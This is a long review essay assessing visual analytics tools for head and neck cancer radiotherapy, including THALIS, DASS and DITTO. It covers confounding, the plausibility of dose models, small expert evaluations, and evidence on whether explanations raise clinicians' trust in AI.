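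The evidence from *Roses Have Thorns* is mixed. *Roses Have Thorns* says in its account of a session that appetite and skin problems "could cause" dry mouth, but it does not quote a clinician saying so. One oncologist quoted by Floricel and colleagues said that patients with such problems "are more likely to get taste problems later on", which describes an association without claiming a cause.

A more worrying comment concerns the system's Sankey diagram, in which bands of different widths connect tumour stage to symptom burden. An oncologist had expected more advanced tumours to bring more side effects, didn't see this in the diagram, and said that "it corrected my assumptions". However, each diagram covers only patients who had the same treatment. Larger tumours often need more intensive treatment, which causes more side effects, so comparing patients within one treatment leaves out a major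 reason for the link. The oncologist's original belief may well be true of patients in general. The treatment group in that case study was also small.

Interactive controls can cause similar mistakes. Many of the systems that Sheng and colleagues reviewed let clinicians change one of a patient's values and see how the prediction changes. The review warns that raising blood pressure while leaving heart rate fixed may give an inaccurate result, because the two often rise together. Even an accurate result would only be the model's prediction for a different patient, not necessarily what would happen if a doctor changed this patient's blood pressure.

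### Many panels or a single screen

The different users of these systems wanted different information, and no single layout suited them all.

| User | What they wanted to know | What suited them |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Which rules and settings work best | Several panels of summary figures |
| Co-developing oncologist | How treatments differ, and why some patients don't fit | Treatments side by side, with access to single patients |
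| Oncologist reading a paper | Where the disease is in each group, and what happened to those patients | A static anatomical figure with outcomes |
| Clinician seeing a patient | What this patient's risk is | A form, then numbers and familiar curves |

*Roses Have Thorns* lets users rearrange the screen. A row of symptom glyphs stays fixed at the top, and each of the four areas below can show any of five views for any treatment. The team could put two treatments side by side, or place a scatterplot of patients beside the symptom rules, and hide anything they did not need for a meeting. The oncologists found the scatterplot intuitive because they already used scatterplots to analyse cohorts.

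This flexibility is useful in research, but it leaves the user to decide what to look at. Two of the professionals interviewed by Sheng and colleagues said that clinicians might need training to understand visual links between one panel and another. Wentzel notes that offering several kinds of explanation on demand can serve mixed audiences but may make a display unmanageably complex. For use in the clinic, the oncologists in *Roses Have Thorns* asked for a different starting point. They wanted to begin with the patient they were treating, find similar patients, and predict late symptoms from those. (DITTO, a later system from the team, has a view of similar patients.)

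The lymph-node team began with interactive displays for a small group of experts, but soon found that the wider audience of journal readers, who can't rearrange a figure, expected static pictures in the style of medical illustrations. For future work, the team planned to stay closer to that style from the start to avoid redesigning everything later.

The collaboration's public risk calculator, which Nipu and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop on visual analytics in healthcare, has the most restricted layout. It uses the records of 4,611 patients from three centres to predict survival and tumour recurrence over ten years. The first design displayed cohort data as soon as the page opened. Clinicians asked for the opening screen to show only the input form, because results shown before anyone had entered a patient could mislead. An earlier version let users see details by hovering over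 the plots, but clinicians also wanted the numbers printed below the charts. Users now follow one fixed path from form to prediction, and the team compares the result to a banking application designed to minimize errors.

In one demonstration, an oncologist entered a patient aged 65 to 75 with a large throat tumour. The calculator predicted a 94% chance of surviving one year and a 37% chance of surviving ten. It labelled the patient's 13% risk of dying within two years as intermediate because the oncologist had set the limits at 5% and 25%. With an upper limit of 10%, it would have labelled the same patient high-risk. Because the label depends on limits the user chooses, the 13% figure is safer to discuss with a patient.

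A year after release, eight clinicians from the three centres gave the calculator an average usability score of 87.81 out of 100, which counts as excellent. Most clinicians already knew survival curves, and even the hardest view took at most five minutes to learn, while the oncologists needed a couple of sessions to learn the rose display in *Roses Have Thorns*. But the survey did not test whether clinicians interpreted the risks correctly. The calculator is also designed for a narrower question and uses more familiar charts, so its score is not evidence that a single screen is better than several panels.

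The simple layout didn't prevent causal misunderstandings either. Some clinicians wanted to enter chemotherapy and see how the prediction changed. But the model learned from past patients whose doctors had chosen their treatment for medical reasons. If those doctors gave chemotherapy mainly to patients with worse tumours, simply adding it as an input could make it look harmful.

The calculator shows less information at first, as do two of the designs in Sheng and colleagues' review. One hides the AI's explanations until the clinician asks for them, and the other hides technical details about the data and the model. An orthopaedic doctor said that details of the dataset made it easy to lose track, but three other interviewees thought it might be better to show critical details, such as where the training data came from, from the start. These designs are based on published systems and professionals'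 opinions, so they reflect common practice but don't prove that clinicians understand more.

Hiding details saves time, but it conflicts with the lymph-node team's advice to show other clinical variables next to the clusters. It seems sensible to hide the algorithm's settings but keep the main confounders visible, because a clinician who hasn't thought of tumour size as an explanation has no reason to click to check it.

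## Why do oncologists reject models that predict well?

Before building DASS, the head and neck team used a program to select the organs whose radiation doses would be used to predict side effects. It often selected the brainstem and the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that runs from the neck into the arm. The team's clinicians said neither was related to those side effects. Other models relied on the dose to the oral cavity, which Wentzel and colleagues regard as a marker of position, not a cause. They write that such models worked well, but that the lack of a plausible cause hindered adoption and ruled the models out as a basis for treatment guidelines. The paper doesn't give the models' scores or the number the clinicians turned down.

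The dose to one organ can be a proxy for the dose to another, as with the neighbouring throat muscles in the swallowing model. If treating certain tumours tends to expose both the salivary glands and the brainstem, brainstem dose will predict dry mouth without causing it. The model may still be good enough for forecasting, but an oncologist who acted on it would protect the brainstem and leave the glands exposed.

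The team therefore required models to be plausible, meaning that a known mechanism had to link the organs in a model to the symptom. It first tried software that infers causal links from data, but gave up because the results were seldom useful for clinical work. DASS instead brings clinicians into the search for models.

### Choosing organs with clinicians

The search in DASS starts from a few organs and tries one change at a time. It adds or removes a single organ or dose value, groups the patients again, and tests how strongly the new clusters are associated with the symptom after adjusting for any confounders the user has selected. The user can compare the result with the current model by p-value or by one of two scores:

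$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L$$

L is the likelihood (how probable the observed symptoms are under the fitted model), k is the number of fitted coefficients, and n is the number of patients. Lower scores are better. Each extra coefficient adds 2 points to AIC and, with 349 patients, about 5.9 to BIC, so a more complicated model has to fit noticeably better to score lower. Wentzel and colleagues count a fall in BIC of at least 2 as reasonable evidence of improvement and a fall of at least 6 as strong evidence.

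DASS shows the results on its organ map, where teal marks changes that would improve the model and beige marks changes that would worsen it. Earlier versions used bar charts and heat maps, but the map reminded users where each organ was and what it did.

Suppose that adding the brainstem to a model would lower its BIC by 4, and adding either the soft or the hard palate would lower it by 3. An automatic search would add the brainstem. Clinicians can accept a BIC one point higher to include the palate instead, because its lining contains small salivary glands. A similar choice arose in practice when the soft and hard palate had identical effects on one model, and the clinicians decided which mattered more.

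The regression contains the cluster labels, not the organ doses, so three clusters based on ten organs need the same number of coefficients as three clusters based on two. When only the organs change, the parameter count and sample size stay the same, and AIC, BIC and the p-value should all rank the candidates in the same order. None of these measures penalizes a long list of organs, so the people using DASS have to keep the list short.

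### The dry-mouth model

In one case study, the team wanted to predict severe dry mouth six months after treatment. Published guidelines gave dose limits for the parotid glands but not for the other salivary glands, so the analysts started with the parotids alone. They sorted the patients into three clusters based on the doses reaching 40% to 55% of each gland.

Dry mouth was more common in the highest-dose cluster, as expected, but the association wasn't statistically significant at the severity the team cared about. The dose map also showed that the low and medium clusters mixed patients who had received very different doses to some organs. The analysts used the organ search to add the submandibular glands and the soft palate and to widen the range to 30–55%. The new clusters were better separated, and the high-dose cluster had a higher odds ratio for dry mouth than before.

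The low-dose cluster unexpectedly also had a high odds ratio. The analysts and oncologists looked at individual patients and found several with very high dry-mouth ratings, although none of their organs had received a notably high dose. The team noted that treatment plans try to spare the parotid glands but not the submandibular glands, and suggested that when one set of glands fails, the glands on the other side make up for a little of the loss.

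This explanation is anatomically reasonable, but a simpler one is that some of these patients may have had dry mouth before radiation could have caused it. The low-dose cluster had the most severe dry mouth at the start of treatment. The paper's supplement offers slight support for this explanation. The high-dose group's AUC was 0.586 for severe dry mouth, and 0.613 when the team counted only patients whose ratings had risen by more than 4 points since the start.

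### Does plausibility make a model better?

A plausible model should transfer better to other hospitals. Suppose that severe dry mouth affects 60% of patients whose salivary glands receive a high dose and 20% of the rest. At hospital A, 80% of patients with a high brainstem dose also have a high gland dose, compared with 20% of those with a low brainstem dose. Hospital B plans treatments differently, and half of its patients receive a high gland dose regardless of their brainstem dose.

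| Patients | Dry mouth at hospital A | Dry mouth at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| High brainstem dose | 52% | 40% |
| Low brainstem dose | 28% | 40% |
| High gland dose | 60% | 60% |
| Low gland dose | 20% | 20% |

A model based on the brainstem would look useful at hospital A but be worthless at hospital B, while one based on the glands would work at both. Testing on more patients from hospital A wouldn't reveal the problem.

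Checking for plausibility also reduces the number of chance findings. If a program tests 40 organs unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If clinicians first cut the list to six, the probability falls to 26%. Doses to neighbouring organs are correlated, so the real figures would be lower, but a shorter list would still produce fewer chance findings.

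The main argument against judging models by plausibility is that clinicians can be wrong about what is plausible. Wentzel and colleagues treat the oral cavity as only a marker of position, but it appears in one of the organ lists they took from the clinical literature for their own comparison models of dry mouth. Small salivary glands line much of the mouth, which is a good reason to include it. Even the brainstem could be relevant, because it contains the nerve centres that control swallowing and saliva. The clinicians may have had good grounds for thinking the doses were too low to harm it, but excluding the brainstem in advance would also exclude any evidence that they were wrong.

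Clinicians can also approve a model too easily. Some of Wentzel and colleagues' earlier models relied on biases and spurious correlations, and the team found that people often accepted them without scepticism unless someone pointed out the problem. An implausible organ puts clinicians off only if they notice it, and they may never question a plausible one that entered the model by chance.

As in the swallowing case, the analysts used the same patients to choose organs and to measure the association, which makes such chance findings likely. Having clinicians approve each organ doesn't remove this bias.

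The supplement reports a five-fold cross-validation, but it uses the same 349 patients. The analysts had already seen all these patients' symptoms when choosing organs, so no patient was truly new to the model. For dry mouth, the clusters built with DASS had an AUC of 0.571, compared with 0.490 for clusters from an automatic grid search, which tries every combination of settings on a fixed list. The recall figures in that comparison imply that 68 patients had severe dry mouth, but the paper counts 153 elsewhere, so it is unclear who counted as severe.

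Even if done perfectly, this test wouldn't show that plausible models predict better. The grid search used only organs that the literature or the clinicians had linked to each symptom, so both sets of models were meant to be plausible. Testing the rejected brainstem models and the accepted gland models at another hospital would be the useful comparison.

An early version of DASS had a panel showing how much each cluster improved predictions under cross-validation. The team removed it because the collaborators preferred traditional statistics with fewer severity thresholds. Removing the panel made the screen more familiar, but it also took away a partial check on whether a set of organs that looked promising would predict anything in patients whose data had not been used to fit the model.

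Clinicians don't reject every surprising finding, though. One oncologist told Floricel and colleagues that a diagram "corrected my assumptions" about tumour stage. In another session, the evaluators were surprised that skin problems during treatment predicted later taste problems, but they took an interest in the finding. These oncologists had helped develop the system, which may have made them more receptive. They also seem to have distinguished links they hadn't expected from links they thought impossible.

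The oncologist may have been too quick to abandon a reasonable belief that tumour stage affects late symptoms, since the session covered only one treatment group of 97 patients. If 45% of 47 patients with advanced tumours had severe late symptoms, compared with 30% of the other 50, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 34 percentage points. A group this small could easily fail to show a real effect of tumour stage. By contrast, clinicians in the same collaboration rejected a model because it contradicted what they knew.

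### Advice that conflicts with a clinician's judgement

Most of the detailed evidence on why clinicians reject a model's advice comes from outside cancer care. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system as they treated four on-screen patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, a model recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

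Seven clinicians ignored the advice every time. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the drug but changing the dose or first waiting to see whether fluids worked. Three either followed or rejected each recommendation completely, and two always accepted at least part of it. Of the 72 decisions made with advice, 45 were unaffected by it, 15 followed it in part and 12 in full. The researchers chose cases where the model differed from usual practice, so clinicians would probably refuse less often in ordinary use.

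Eight clinicians expected the model to follow treatment guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. One of them said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Five, mostly the more experienced, judged the advice by what they would have done themselves. No one had tested the model on live patients, so nobody could tell whether the clinicians were right to reject its advice. Some evidence suggests that earlier vasopressors can help, so they may have rejected some good advice.

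Explanations sometimes gave them a further reason to refuse. One clinician asked why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that reflects kidney function, would favour fluids over vasopressors. She or he found no answer and went against the model. The chart showed which measurements had placed the patient in one of 750 groups, but not why the model preferred a particular treatment for that group. An oncologist reading the dose rules in DASS could have the same difficulty, since those rules describe who belongs to a cluster without explaining why its members develop symptoms.

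Clinicians can have equally weak reasons for trusting a model that agrees with them. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screened patients at a Danish online clinic. The model used questionnaires and personal details to predict which of four treatments a patient needed. One psychologist trusted it more after using it because "it agrees with me", but added that they might both be wrong. Another wanted to know why certain personal details affected the prediction, because the display "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

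The psychologists did accept surprising predictions that they could check. One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists couldn't tell what treatment he needed. The model predicted treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer they had overlooked, where the patient said he had a phobia. They could confirm this in the record within seconds, whereas nobody can check that quickly whether radiation dose to the brainstem causes dry mouth.

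Cancer specialists also seem to prefer explanations that resemble their own reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about a system that uses scans to determine how far a cancer has spread. Trust was strongest when the explanation followed clinical reasoning, and an abstract format often undermined it. Confidence also fell when an explanation exposed an error. Clinicians should lose confidence in that case, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed.

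### Information the model doesn't have

Clinicians often know things about a patient that never reach the model. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said they would gather more information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. They couldn't do these checks in the experiment, but they knew the information was missing and considered it more reliable than anything in the model's data.

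All five Danish psychologists objected that the model couldn't read what patients had written in their own words. One said a patient's scores could suggest clear depression while the text showed that the clinic should turn the patient away. They would let the model send straightforward cases to an interview, but not refuse anyone treatment.

In HIV care, the missing information was often about patients' living conditions. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff at a South Carolina clinic, including four physicians, three pharmacists and two social workers, and showed them a mock-up of a system for predicting when treatment would stop controlling the virus. Staff said that homelessness, money problems and lack of family support often determine whether patients take their medicine, but the mock-up left out much of this.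 They thought the underlying model needed these facts even though its AUC was 0.851, far higher than the scores of the DASS models.

DASS had a similar gap in the dry-mouth case, where radiation dose alone couldn't explain why some patients in the low-dose cluster had severe symptoms. An oncologist who knows a patient had dry mouth before treatment has good reason to discount a prediction based only on dose.

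### Predictions that don't help, and extra work

An accurate prediction can still be useless to clinicians. "I need something to intervene on," one participant told Wu and colleagues, adding that a glance at the viral load already showed who was at risk. Others wanted the system to suggest what to do next. One imagined a breakdown attributing 15% of a patient's predicted risk to homelessness, so that a social worker could look for housing. Such a breakdown would show how much homelessness contributed to the prediction, but not how much the risk would fall if the patient found a home.

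The most practical objection to the brainstem models is probably that protecting the brainstem wouldn't be expected to prevent dry mouth. By contrast, a planner can at least try to keep the dose to a gland below a threshold, and an oncologist in the DASS project praised the dose rules because they could "translate our results into practical applications".

Advice can also be impractical because of how the modellers prepared the data. The sepsis model sorted fluid doses into five levels according to how common they were in past records. Patients received little fluid in most four-hour periods, so the third level was only 75 millilitres. Guidelines suggest about 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person. One clinician compared the model's dose to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians were also unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four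 hours when they would normally check its effect after one or two.

Working out why a model disagrees also takes time. Clinicians in the sepsis study rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw a ranked list of treatments than when they had no AI advice. Clinicians always saw the list last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference, but one described spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendations came from. The cancer-staging interviews suggest that the explanations clinicians trusted most also took more effort to understand.

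To limit this work, one participant in the HIV study suggested opening an explanation only when the model's risk estimate differed from their own. This would save time on routine cases, but mistakes shared by the clinician and the model would go unexamined, including those that a plausibility check tends to miss because they fit the clinician's expectations.

Some clinicians would hesitate to use a model even if its advice were plausible and useful. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that a system was safe for the patients at the cardiologist's own hospital. That demand is sound for radiotherapy models because the relationship between doses to different organs can change with local planning methods.

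Responsibility is a separate concern. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, describes a focus group in which radiation oncologists and medical physicists were unsure who would be accountable for decisions made with AI and how much human oversight those decisions needed. Even with better organ choices or clearer rules, a hospital would still have to decide who is responsible for the treatment plan when a doctor follows the model and the patient is harmed, and who is responsible when the doctor overrides it.

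## How well have these oncology systems been tested?

Nobody knows yet whether the head and neck cancer systems help doctors, and a hospital needs to know that before it decides when doctors may overrule a model. The designers showed the systems to small groups of experts, many of whom had helped build them, and recorded their comments. The papers don't report any test of whether clinicians read the displays correctly or made better decisions with them.

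The collaboration has described four such systems in detail. The newest, *DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024), is a digital twin, a computer simulation that predicts how a patient would respond to different treatments. It is meant to help oncologists decide, for example, whether to add chemotherapy to radiation.

| System | Who evaluated it | Who operated it | What the team recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
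| THALIS | 1 data-mining specialist and 3 radiation oncologists, all co-authors | The first author | Comments |
| *Roses Have Thorns* | 4 model builders and 3 oncologists, nearly all co-authors | The first author in the case studies; evaluators also tried it alone | Comments and preferred views |
| DASS | The project's own data scientists and 3 oncologists; separately, 8 data scientists | A data scientist in the case studies | Comments; ratings of usefulness and usability |
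| DITTO | 11 physicians who had not designed it; later, 1 clinician and 1 data-mining researcher | The physicians, after a demonstration; not stated for the case studies | Comments and interviews |

### What happened in the sessions

Floricel and colleagues ran two THALIS case studies by video call, in which oncologists thought aloud and told the first author what to click. Only the second covered association rules, which the team added after the first. The feedback was enthusiastic. The most senior oncologist said of the meetings, "I get so much material for future research." Another, who had seen that fatigue and drowsiness were linked, said, "I really need to discuss these issues with my patients." This comment came closest to describing a change in care, but the paper doesn't report whether the discussions took place.

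The *Roses Have Thorns* evaluation lasted longer, with several hour-long demonstrations over four months before the case studies. It's unclear how many people took part. Floricel and colleagues list four model builders and three oncologists, then mention one more oncology researcher "beyond the six domain expert coauthors". But the paper has only six authors, two of them at MD Anderson, so the extra researcher is probably the third oncologist. That would make seven evaluators, including all six authors, and the first author was operating the tool.

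The case studies were also focus groups, so the evaluators heard one another's opinions before giving their own. One oncologist said that for "quantitative decision-making, this is very strong", but nobody had used the system to make a treatment decision.

For DASS, four of the group's data scientists built models over several months, and three oncologists judged the results favourably. Eight data scientists rated the system highly in an anonymous online questionnaire. Three were senior members of the group who had attended walkthroughs but had not directly designed DASS, and five were the junior outsiders who struggled with displays based on radiotherapy charts. Wentzel and colleagues reasonably chose data scientists because they are the intended users of the model-building panels, but their ratings are not evidence that an oncologist could use the system.

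DITTO had the most independent audience. None of the eleven physicians, all from MD Anderson's head and neck group, had helped design it, though several knew the data. They saw a demonstration of an early version, tried it through an online link, and discussed it. They disagreed more than the co-developers of the earlier systems seem to have. Some had no interest in seeing similar patients, while others called that view their favourite. Many wanted only the recommended treatment and the survival prediction, so the team moved the other panels out of the main view. Wentzel and colleagues also report that unusual glyphs had been less successful with wider audiences. In *Roses Have Thorns*, by contrast, oncologists who had spent months with the rose glyphs ranked them highest.

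A clinician with nine years' experience and a data-mining researcher were the only two participants in the case studies of the finished DITTO. They examined two patients, one for whom the system's models agreed and one for whom they didn't, and the discussion revealed a possible racial bias in the recommendations. The team based its closing interview on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, but the paper gives no scores.

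### What experts can and can't establish

Sessions like these are good at finding errors. In *Roses Have Thorns*, they revealed the data-preparation mistake and the patient with missing ratings. Both findings would be just as reliable if a co-author had made them alone, because anyone can check the data.

A few people can uncover many problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people will run into it is

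$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A test with three people has a 70% chance of revealing a problem that affects a third of users, and a test with eleven people has a 99% chance. For a problem that affects one in ten users, the chances are 27% with three people and 69% with eleven.

Asking a few people can't establish how common an opinion is. If three randomly chosen oncologists all liked a tool, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all oncologists who would like it would run from 29% to 100%. If all of eleven randomly chosen oncologists liked it, the interval would start at 72%. Co-authors are also far from a random sample. They have learned to read the drawings, so they won't have a beginner's problems, and they have an interest in the project's success.

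Having a developer operate the tool hides other difficulties. An oncologist who can't find something can ask, and the developer can correct a misreading before it does harm. This is sensible in a research meeting, but a clinician alone with a patient wouldn't have that help.

The sessions also didn't compare THALIS with any other way of showing the rules. The oncologists were struck by the link between taste problems and mouth sores in THALIS, but they might have noticed it just as quickly in a table of the top 20 rules. To find out, the team would have had to give some oncologists the table and others the network.

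No one scored the evaluators' conclusions as right or wrong. *Roses Have Thorns* presents a diagram changing an oncologist's mind about tumour stage as a success, although the original belief may have been correct. Surprise is a poor measure of insight because a spurious rule can surprise an expert as much as a real one. The THALIS oncologists planned studies to check their hypotheses about which symptoms occur together. Those results would be much better evidence of the tool's value than the excitement in the meeting.

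Praise is also weak evidence that a display is sound, since people often accepted even Wentzel and colleagues' flawed earlier models. Floricel and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that their evaluation "proves the value" of THALIS for clinical work as well as research.

### The designers' defence

The designers have a serious argument for testing with so few people. Trained experts are scarce, and a short test with many untrained users would not capture the slow thinking that scientific work needs. The team follows activity-centred design, which Marai (2018), in *Activity-Centered Domain Characterization for Problem-Driven Scientific Visualization*, presents as an enhancement of human-centred design. This approach starts from the tasks and activities people carry out, and judges a tool by the value of the activity it supports, not only by how many people use it. Floricel and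 colleagues argue that a tool for two researchers who will cure Alzheimer's disease is worth no less than one that helps a large population choose names for pets. The *L-VISP* team, which has a single radiation oncology expert, makes the same argument for its symptom-prediction system.

The argument is right about how much a tool is worth if it works. But someone still has to test whether it helps the two researchers cure the disease, and testing is more urgent because their work is important.

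The defence also suits some of these systems better than others. DASS and *Roses Have Thorns* are mainly for people who build such models, and there may be only a handful of them in the world. A long case study with real data is close to how they would use these systems. DITTO is for clinicians choosing treatments, and the THALIS team hoped its tool would help doctors explain symptoms to patients, so both have much larger audiences. Oncologists are busy, but the DITTO team assembled eleven physicians for one session, and Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 24 intensive care clinicians for their sepsis experiment.

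The papers on THALIS, DASS and DITTO all support the team's choice of method by stating that activity-centred design succeeds in 63% of cases and human-centred design in 25%, citing Marai's paper. Wentzel and colleagues add that the figures come from a survey of design studies. None of the three papers explains what counted as a success, who judged it, or how many projects the survey covered.

The number of projects matters a great deal. If the figures came from 5 successes in 8 projects and 2 in 8, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With 63 in 100 and 25 in 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even then, the design teams presumably chose their own methods, so the more successful teams may also have had better data or more committed collaborators. *A Design Study Process Model for Medical Visualization* (2025) uses the same two percentages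 to compare design studies (projects that build a visualization for a particular group of experts) with human-centred design, which is a different comparison. Neither version deserves much weight without the underlying counts.

A design method's average success rate can't show that a particular tool works. Floricel and colleagues accept this, and say they evaluated THALIS because no design approach is foolproof.

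### How other teams test explanations

Small evaluations are common in medical AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working model. It excluded another 84 healthcare papers because they reported no evaluation with users, so the head and neck team did more than many others.

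The 82 studies averaged 34.5 participants, but a few large ones raise that figure. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only 6 of those 21 listed the small sample as a limitation. Suppose 8 of 16 clinicians see an explanation and all 8 answer a question correctly, compared with 5 of the 8 who don't see it. Even if the explanation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five.

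Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study when participants are hard to find, because it is more informative than a quantitative study of a few people. This supports the head and neck team's use of long case studies and suggests that the oncologists' detailed comments on DASS are more useful than the eight sets of ratings.

The review also counted what researchers measured:

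| What researchers measured | Studies out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 |
| How well people performed the task | 23 |
| Reliance | 2 |

The figure for understanding is less reassuring than it looks, because researchers most often just asked people whether they understood. Only two studies used questionnaires to find out how participants thought the model worked. The figure for reliance is low partly because the reviewers define reliance as willingness to hand the decision to the machine. Ten other studies looked at whether explanations changed people's answers or views, or how often people agreed with the system. These measures are closer to what Lee and See meant by reliance.

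Medical and visualization researchers also test for different purposes. In *Grand Challenge*, a short proposal based on their experience of collaborations between the two fields, von Wyl and Bernard (2025) describe health science as mainly confirmatory. Researchers register a hypothesis in advance, estimate an effect, and expect others to confirm it with independent patients at several sites. Visual analytics is mainly exploratory. Researchers revise their questions as they look at existing data, and they validate a tool by whether people find it usable and gain insights from it.

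The difference can mislead readers when both fields use the same words. Floricel and colleagues describe their results as "clinically validated" by oncology experts, meaning that the experts examined them and thought they made sense. A doctor would probably think it meant the rules had predicted symptoms correctly in new patients. von Wyl and Bernard want shared glossaries to prevent such misunderstandings. They also want projects to combine an exploratory stage with a confirmatory one. The head and neck work has mostly stayed at the exploratory stage.

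Another team recently evaluated its system in a similar way. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (Huang, Lu and Ma, 2026) presents a system that estimates cancer patients' risk of death week by week from records of which staff read or wrote each patient's notes. The developers demonstrated it in two video sessions, attended by 13 and 11 people. Some people attended both, and most participants were already working on the wider project. The team recorded and transcribed the discussions and grouped the comments by theme, but did not measure understanding or performance.

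The paper is unusually open about the experts' objections, though. The developers had compared two colorectal cancer patients, each cared for by 230 staff but with estimated risks of 86.5% and 46.0%. A clinician asked whether the patients had the same stage of cancer and the same time to first treatment, since otherwise the disease itself might explain the gap. The team improved the analysis in response by choosing two patients at the same stage for the second case study. Experts also warned that heavy staff activity might reflect complications rather than good coordination. Huang and colleagues therefore present their findings as hypotheses to test in larger matched groups.

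### A record from one collaboration

The four head and neck evaluations are not independent. Marai, Guadalupe Canahuate of the University of Iowa and C. David Fuller of MD Anderson are authors of all four papers. A second MD Anderson researcher is also an author of the THALIS, DASS and *Roses Have Thorns* papers, each of which reports the views of three oncologists. These three papers almost certainly report favourable views from fewer than nine different oncologists. The patients also came from a single hospital, so its treatment or record-keeping habits could affect all four systems.

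Wentzel and colleagues mention two related tools built by other groups. BladderRunner clusters prostate cancer patients by bladder shape, and VAPOR extends that work to the side effects of radiotherapy. Of the 82 studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, four used rule-based explanations in cancer care or cancer imaging. Three of them measured how well people performed their task with the system, so a scarcity of experts hasn't prevented such tests elsewhere in oncology.

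## Do explanations make clinicians trust a model more?

The head and neck papers report no trust scores, so the evidence has to come from other fields, mainly AI for medical imaging. Clinicians in those fields usually report somewhat more trust when a model's output comes with an explanation, but the increase is often small, and some of the more careful studies found none. Trust depends much more on whether the output matches the clinician's own judgment.

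### Two reviews with different totals

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose mainly when explanations were clear, concise and relevant to clinical practice. Complex or contradictory explanations could undermine it. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies of medical imaging, 33 of which measured trust or confidence directly.

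| Effect on trust | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| Mixed | 2 | 7 |
| No effect, or no conclusion | 3 | 1 |
| Fall | 0 | 1 |

The two reviews may not disagree, although the imaging review's result looks more positive. Rosenbacke and colleagues' figure of 50% comes from only ten studies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%, which includes the imaging review's 73%. The imaging review is also more recent, with almost half of its studies published in 2025, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues searched the literature in March 2023.

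The imaging review also used a looser standard for a positive result. In 20 of its 51 studies, clinicians rated the explanations without any formal comparison. Ten doctors who give a heat map 4 out of 5 for trust might have given the prediction alone a 4 as well. One survey of 97 clinicians found high trust ratings for heat maps, but its design couldn't show that the heat maps had caused them. The review also puts trust in the model and clinicians' confidence in one category, although a doctor can become surer of a diagnosis without trusting the model more.

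The older review has a similar problem. Its largest positive study, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan. Those who found AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust them, but doctors who like AI may rate both explainability and trust highly. Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations and found little or no effect on trust. A count of studies gives each of these the same weight as a study in which two physicians rated three systems.

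Both reviews had few strong studies to rely on. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten of theirs. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of theirs as high-risk, and about two thirds involved ten clinicians or fewer. The largest study in their review had 118 participants, but these weren't medical experts, and the study compared types of explanation with one another. The totals suggest that trust rises more often than it falls, but they don't show by how much.

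### How large was the rise in the melanoma study?

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments with clinicians. The 116 participants tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed the features the AI had found, such as thick branching lines, outlined them on the image, and gave the AI's confidence. For each image, clinicians rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 10.

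Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.52%, but the average ratings in their paper rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5%. They don't explain the gap, but it could come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images. For example, if trust rose from 2 to 4 on one image and fell from 8 to 6 on another, the changes would be +100% and −25%. The average change would be +37.5%, even though the average rating stayed at 5.

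The explanations may not have caused all of this small rise. Everyone saw them last, after getting used to the AI, and no comparison group saw the plain diagnoses twice. The last phase also added the text, outlines and confidence level together, so it's impossible to tell which of them mattered.

Agreement with the AI was linked to a much bigger difference in trust. Across both AI phases, trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it didn't. That 2.75-point gap is about twelve times the rise in trust between the phases. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often once they saw explanations, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. If trust were always 7.55 after agreement and 4.8 after disagreement, the increase in agreement alone would raise average trust by about 0.07 points, more than a quarter of the observed rise. We can't tell from the scores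 whether clinicians trusted the AI because they agreed with it or agreed because they trusted it.

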